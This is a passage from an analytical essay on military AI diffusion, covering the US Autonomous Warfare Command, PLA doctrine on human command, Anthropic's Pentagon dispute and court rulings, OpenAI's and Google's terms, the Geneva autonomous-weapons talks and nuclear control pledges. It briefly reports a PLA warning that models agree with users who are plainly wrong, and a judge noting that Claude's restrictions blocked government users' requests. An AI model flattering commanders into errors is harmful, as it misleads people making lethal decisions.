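| Shorter human review | Less than none, since it saves staff | Small | Fast, and hard to see from outside |
| Swarms in place of crewed aircraft | High in total | Large | Slow |

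On this reasoning, reduced human review of AI output is the expansion that spreads most easily between militaries, because it requires no new equipment and no general loses a command.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argued that armed forces seldom change how they fight on their own, but that a serious threat leads civilian leaders to make them change. In the late 1930s the Royal Air Force still wanted to put bombers first, but ministers alarmed by Germany pushed it to spend more on fighters. Threatened states do not always reform successfully, however. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that states often copy late or incompletely, and that a vulnerable state may try to counter a leading power's methods with something new. Russia attempted military reforms in 1992, 1997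 and 2003 without transforming its forces, and succeeded only with the one that began in 2008, according to Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. The command is to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" and that no single type of drone wins wars. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

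This looks like imitation, with the world's richest armed force learning from a much poorer one that has been fighting with cheap drones for years. But it was slow. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, called for weapons that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Her program, Replicator, was to field thousands of autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China, according to *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). Three years after her call, the Pentagon was still struggling to buy and deploy cheap drones in large numbers.

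Adoption-capacity theory explains the delay better than Waltz's theory does. Money was never the main obstacle, and Hegseth chose an organizational remedy. He wants career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare, which Horowitz (citing the political scientist Stephen Rosen) considers essential because officers will not commit to a specialty that offers no advancement. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command. The two leaders of Project Agincourt answer directly to Hegseth, much as Posen would expect when a civilian decides that the services are moving too slowly. It is harder to say whether Hegseth was responding to a threat or to enthusiasm for the technology.

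The command's approved mission does not mention who chooses targets, although its name suggests that machines will make the decisions. A memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained describes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. If the enemy fires a $1 million interceptor at a $1,000 drone, the attacker wins that exchange even if a pilot flew the drone all the way. The published plans do not remove human approval, and any autonomous weapon the command acquires would still fall under Directive 3000.09.

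Pressure to give the drones more autonomy could come later, if the command has far more drones than operators. If it buys 100,000 drones and trains 10,000 operators, it can either leave most of the drones unused or let each operator launch several that need little attention. So the ratio of drones to operators will be a better indicator than the command's name of whether AI stays in a support role.

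The project is named after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Hegseth cited the battle to show that cheap weapons can defeat expensive ones. Vincent notes that Hegseth left out that France won the war. The longbow was also hard to copy for the reason Horowitz gives. The bow was cheap, but an archer needed years of practice.

### Chinese imitation and Chinese doubts

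China provides the most direct evidence of a rival studying an American war. In April 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a commentary urging the PLA to integrate AI faster. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first in which AI played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results, and said the campaign had "validated" AI's military value.

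Those are support roles. By the American account, people approved every strike in the war that impressed the commentator, so a China that copied it faithfully would build something like Maven and have an officer give final approval. If the American reviews were short, China might copy that too.

The PLA had started long before that war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems, including targeting tools, and one was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. They are evidence of what the PLA wanted, but not of what it received or how it uses those systems.

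Part of the motive fits the theory, because many requests aimed to counter American strengths at sea and in space. But Probasco and colleagues also found that the PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is a different kind of offset from the one in the table above, because China has plenty of soldiers but lacks officers with experience of war.

Chinese military writers have repeatedly said that machines must not replace commanders. An article in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024 called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Another article warned that models tend to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, and called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, the South China Morning Post reported.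 Wang Ronghui, a Chinese military scholar, argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity, according to Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026).

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched *PLA Daily* for articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. If the share of AI articles that included this statement had stayed the same, there would have been about 117 in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI. The share still rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent, which is at least not what one would expect from an institution preparing its readers for machine command.

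Lim cautions that the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, so its articles show the approved position and not what officers believe or do. That position also allows a good deal of autonomy. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command at the strategic level but to have only limited control over machines in tactical combat, which would be consistent with letting a drone choose which truck to attack.

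Domestic politics could give China's leaders a stronger reason to hand more to machines than the balance of power does. By early 2026 Xi Jinping had lost or removed five of the six members he appointed to the commission in 2022, including its most experienced commanders. Lim suggests that Xi may be looking to software to make up for officers he does not trust. If so, the purges also make the software less likely to work, because it would depend on reports from those same officers, and frightened officers may exaggerate their units' readiness. Target recognition would suffer much less because it relies on sensors.

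### Middle powers

Horowitz (2018) attributes the appeal of AI in countries such as Australia, Canada and much of Europe to a shortage of people. These countries have money but small populations or high wages, and machines let them replace soldiers with capital. South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous sentry weapon, for its dangerous border even though it has a strong ally in the United States, so an alliance evidently does not remove the wish to automate.

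Diplomacy in 2026 offers a rough test of whether states that doubt an ally are less willing to accept limits. In February, 35 of the 85 states at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding statement, according to JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026). About 60 had endorsed each of the two earlier statements. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn connect the drop to upheaval in American relations with allies. Governments unsure where they will stand with Washington find it hard to commit to principles that the great powers might oppose.

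That fits the example in which B can no longer count on C, but it fits equally well with allies holding back because the United States did and they didn't want to annoy it. A government might not sign either because it is preparing to defend itself alone or because it is following its protector. What these governments buy would be better evidence. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, which shows that an alliance can give its members the leading member's software as well as protection.

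Israel fits the prediction badly. It has had strong American support for decades, yet CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) notes that it was among the states that refused to sign. It was also early to adopt both autonomous weapons and targeting software. A powerful ally may make restraint less risky for a state without making the state want it.

### Copying what works

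These predictions depend on whether wider autonomy wins wars. If drones that choose their own targets clearly beat drones with pilots, the theory predicts that states will copy them, and that states with weak allies will probably hurry to do so. If such drones waste ammunition or hit their own side, it predicts that states will not adopt them. If forces that used careful human review did better, it would predict that this practice spreads. In Ukraine, one thing that worked against jamming was a cable that kept the pilot connected to the drone, and an army could copy that instead of adopting autonomy.

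States also have to judge from a distance what works. After the Iran war, they had to guess how much the software had contributed compared with American control of the air. Horowitz (2026) describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and eventually judge it about right. Imitators would copy weapons that do not work in the first stage and ignore ones that do in the second, like the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster ones that were already reliable.

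Mearsheimer thinks Waltz's theory is better at explaining how states should behave than how they have behaved, and that criticism applies here too. A government can copy a method because it looks modern, or refuse one that would have saved it.

No war has yet given states a clear example to imitate. In Iran, the side with the faster targeting software was also far stronger in every other respect. In Ukraine, both sides have guided drones, but people still pick most of the targets. If a weaker state won a short war with weapons that chose their own targets, other general staffs would find that much harder to ignore.

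## Limits written into contracts, statutes and treaties

Companies, legislators and diplomats have tried to put limits on military AI in writing so that the limits would hold even when a war or a rival made them inconvenient. Several of these limits came under such pressure in 2026. The best publicly documented was a clause in a software supplier's terms of use.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones; for example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. They still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

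Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions affected most of what Claude did in Maven. A model that drafts options for an officer to approve is not waging autonomous warfare, the one transfer of authority that Anthropic had ruled out. Beyond restricting surveillance, the exceptions did little to stop the Pentagon from giving Claude more users and tasks, and they set no minimum time for an officer to review its suggestions.

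Anthropic also had no way to check that the Pentagon kept to the terms, other than to ask. Lin found that the limit was purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record describe the company raising concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, nevertheless cited the company's questioning as a reason to distrust it.

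The dispute over the terms had started in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include a similar permission.

Amodei gave two reasons for refusing. He said that Claude could not yet do these jobs reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which he and his colleagues had founded the company. The first reason weakens as models improve. If the Pentagon had accepted the clause for that reason, it could have come back a year later with better test results and asked Anthropic to remove it.

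On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Lin observed that the two threats implied Claude was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

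### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, which sent Anthropic to two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
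| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None once the model is installed | Continues through the training of each new version |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

The two results can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about the motive. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 despite the company's years of campaigning for AI safety, and took action only when the negotiations broke down. Lin gave more weight to Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons, and to the lack of any recorded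 supply chain concern before the ultimatum.

Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with an update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before approving it, and she found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such tampering. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was less reassured. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In at least one of these instances, a health agency was using the commercial model, which had stricter safeguards than the national security version.

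War also made the courts more cautious. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was meanwhile working out how to adopt Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, for cyber defence.

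Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Lin herself wrote that it may choose any AI vendor it likes. Under her ruling, a supplier that insists on a limit loses the Pentagon as a customer. The appeals ruling means it can also lose the business of contractors who would have used its product in their work for the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

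On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The government was also likely to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), so both rulings may still change.

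### Who should set the limit

Trump and Hegseth objected to a company setting any limits at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals majority made the same point in milder language, leaving it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

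The case against letting companies set these limits has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company could also forbid uses that most citizens support, or change its terms under a new owner. Commanders who relied on five suppliers might have to remember five sets of exceptions in battle. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from a red line. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, which would hardly have been enough time for such a call.

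The argument for deferring to elected officials is weaker as a defence of "all lawful uses", because the law leaves much undecided. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the executive branch can rewrite it. Congress is also elected, but Senator Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force was still a proposal when Hegseth refused to accept anything less than all lawful uses. If elected officials haven't yet decided whether a person must approve each strike, deferring to them leaves the decision to the Pentagon. And a company that declines to sell a product for a particular purpose isn't vetoing an operation, as long as the military can buy a substitute.

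One company's limit does little to restrain an armed force, which can usually buy a model without that limit from another company. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of insisting on a given limit. The chance that all five insist is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If fear of exclusion lowers each company's chance to 50 percent, the chance that all five insist falls to 3 percent.

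### OpenAI's terms and Google's old pledge

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the break with Anthropic became public. OpenAI (2026) lists three red lines, which bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to the limits the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

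OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The ban on directing autonomous weapons reportedly applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, the ban may exclude very little.

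OpenAI said its contract locks in the laws on autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree, citing the published contract language and about 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, the Pentagon could loosen the contract's limit by loosening its own directive, which was due for revision within months.

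OpenAI is better able to check how its model is used than Anthropic was. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own safety software there, including classifiers that it can update to detect forbidden uses. But a model in a data centre could still send targets to a drone swarm over a network, so keeping it off the drones doesn't by itself keep it out of targeting decisions. The arrangement also seems inconsistent with the case against Anthropic, which rested partly on a supplier's power to change how its model behaves. OpenAI describes having such a power while the Pentagon is using the system. Presumably the Pentagon objects less when the company has accepted its contract language.

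In 2018, after its employees protested over Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those limits in February 2025. No court or customer had forced the change, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. In explaining the new principles, Google executives cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead its development.

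| Company | What it ruled out | Who could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | AI for weapons; surveillance that violates international norms | Google | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Only the Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic kept the limit and the Pentagon excluded it |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Directing autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance; high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI, through software it runs | No publicly known test |

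Anthropic's case is evidence that a company will sometimes keep a limit at great expense. The company told the court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the limit now restrains only Anthropic, because the Pentagon can use other suppliers' models for the work on the terms it wanted.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

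A treaty could bind every supplier and army in the countries that joined it. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

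Most governments at the talks wanted to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections.

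The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 members had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance that none would object is only 28 percent. With two determined opponents, the majority could only keep weakening its proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes through the last night:

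| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
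| By 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised accepting "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text, that week and at an expert meeting in September. A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

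The veto matters more than the choice of verb. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate", it could have refused the finished protocol two years later or declined to ratify it. States that want binding rules could instead write a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. About 160 countries still belong to that ban, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all began to withdraw because they feared Russia and wanted the option of laying mines along their borders. They left lawfully, by giving six months' notice. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably contain a similar withdrawal clause, and the states most likely to use it would again be those that expected to fight.

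The Geneva talks also leave out most of the software that armies use today. The United Nations guidance that JURIST cites defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, however quickly the officer approves them. Diplomats discuss such programs in separate United Nations talks on AI in the military domain, but so far they have only exchanged views. A ban that covered only autonomous weapons might make nominal approval more common, since a government could comply by keeping a person to approve each strike.

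### Human control of nuclear weapons

Promises about nuclear weapons have fared better. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government is publicly known to have broken that commitment, although neither has since faced a nuclear crisis that would test it.

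A month later, Congress passed the defence authorization act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is a statement of policy, so it carries no penalty and authorizes no inspections. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

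All of these texts protect human control over the final decision better than over the information behind it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The US statement with China mentions only the decision. A leader could comply with it while relying on software to judge whether an attack was under way, and then have four minutes to accept or reject the software's assessment. Human review could become less thorough here too without violating the statement.

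A state gives up much less by promising human control of nuclear weapons than of drones. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a handful of people in each can order their use. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, whereas American forces struck thousands of targets in Iran. Waiting for a person to decide on a nuclear launch therefore does not slow daily operations. Submarines that can survive a first strike also reduce the need to decide quickly.

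A mistake with nuclear weapons would be catastrophic for the state that made it, and its rivals know this. In terms of the earlier games, most nuclear states are probably better off keeping a person in charge even if a rival does not. A pledge that matches what a government already wants needs little enforcement. A similar pledge from a unit that sends out drones without pilots would need more, because the unit bears much less of the harm from a mistake.

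Nobody can yet verify the nuclear pledges. An inspector would need to examine warning and command systems, which are among a nuclear state's most secret systems because a rival who understood them could try to disable them before attacking. American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's missiles and warheads, but those counts could not have shown whether the pledges were being kept. The treaty that provided for them, which never included China, expired in February 2026.

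States whose weapons might not survive a first strike are the most tempted to automate. Rivals would most want to inspect these states' command systems, but inspections would be hardest to arrange there because these states would have the most to lose by letting rivals in.
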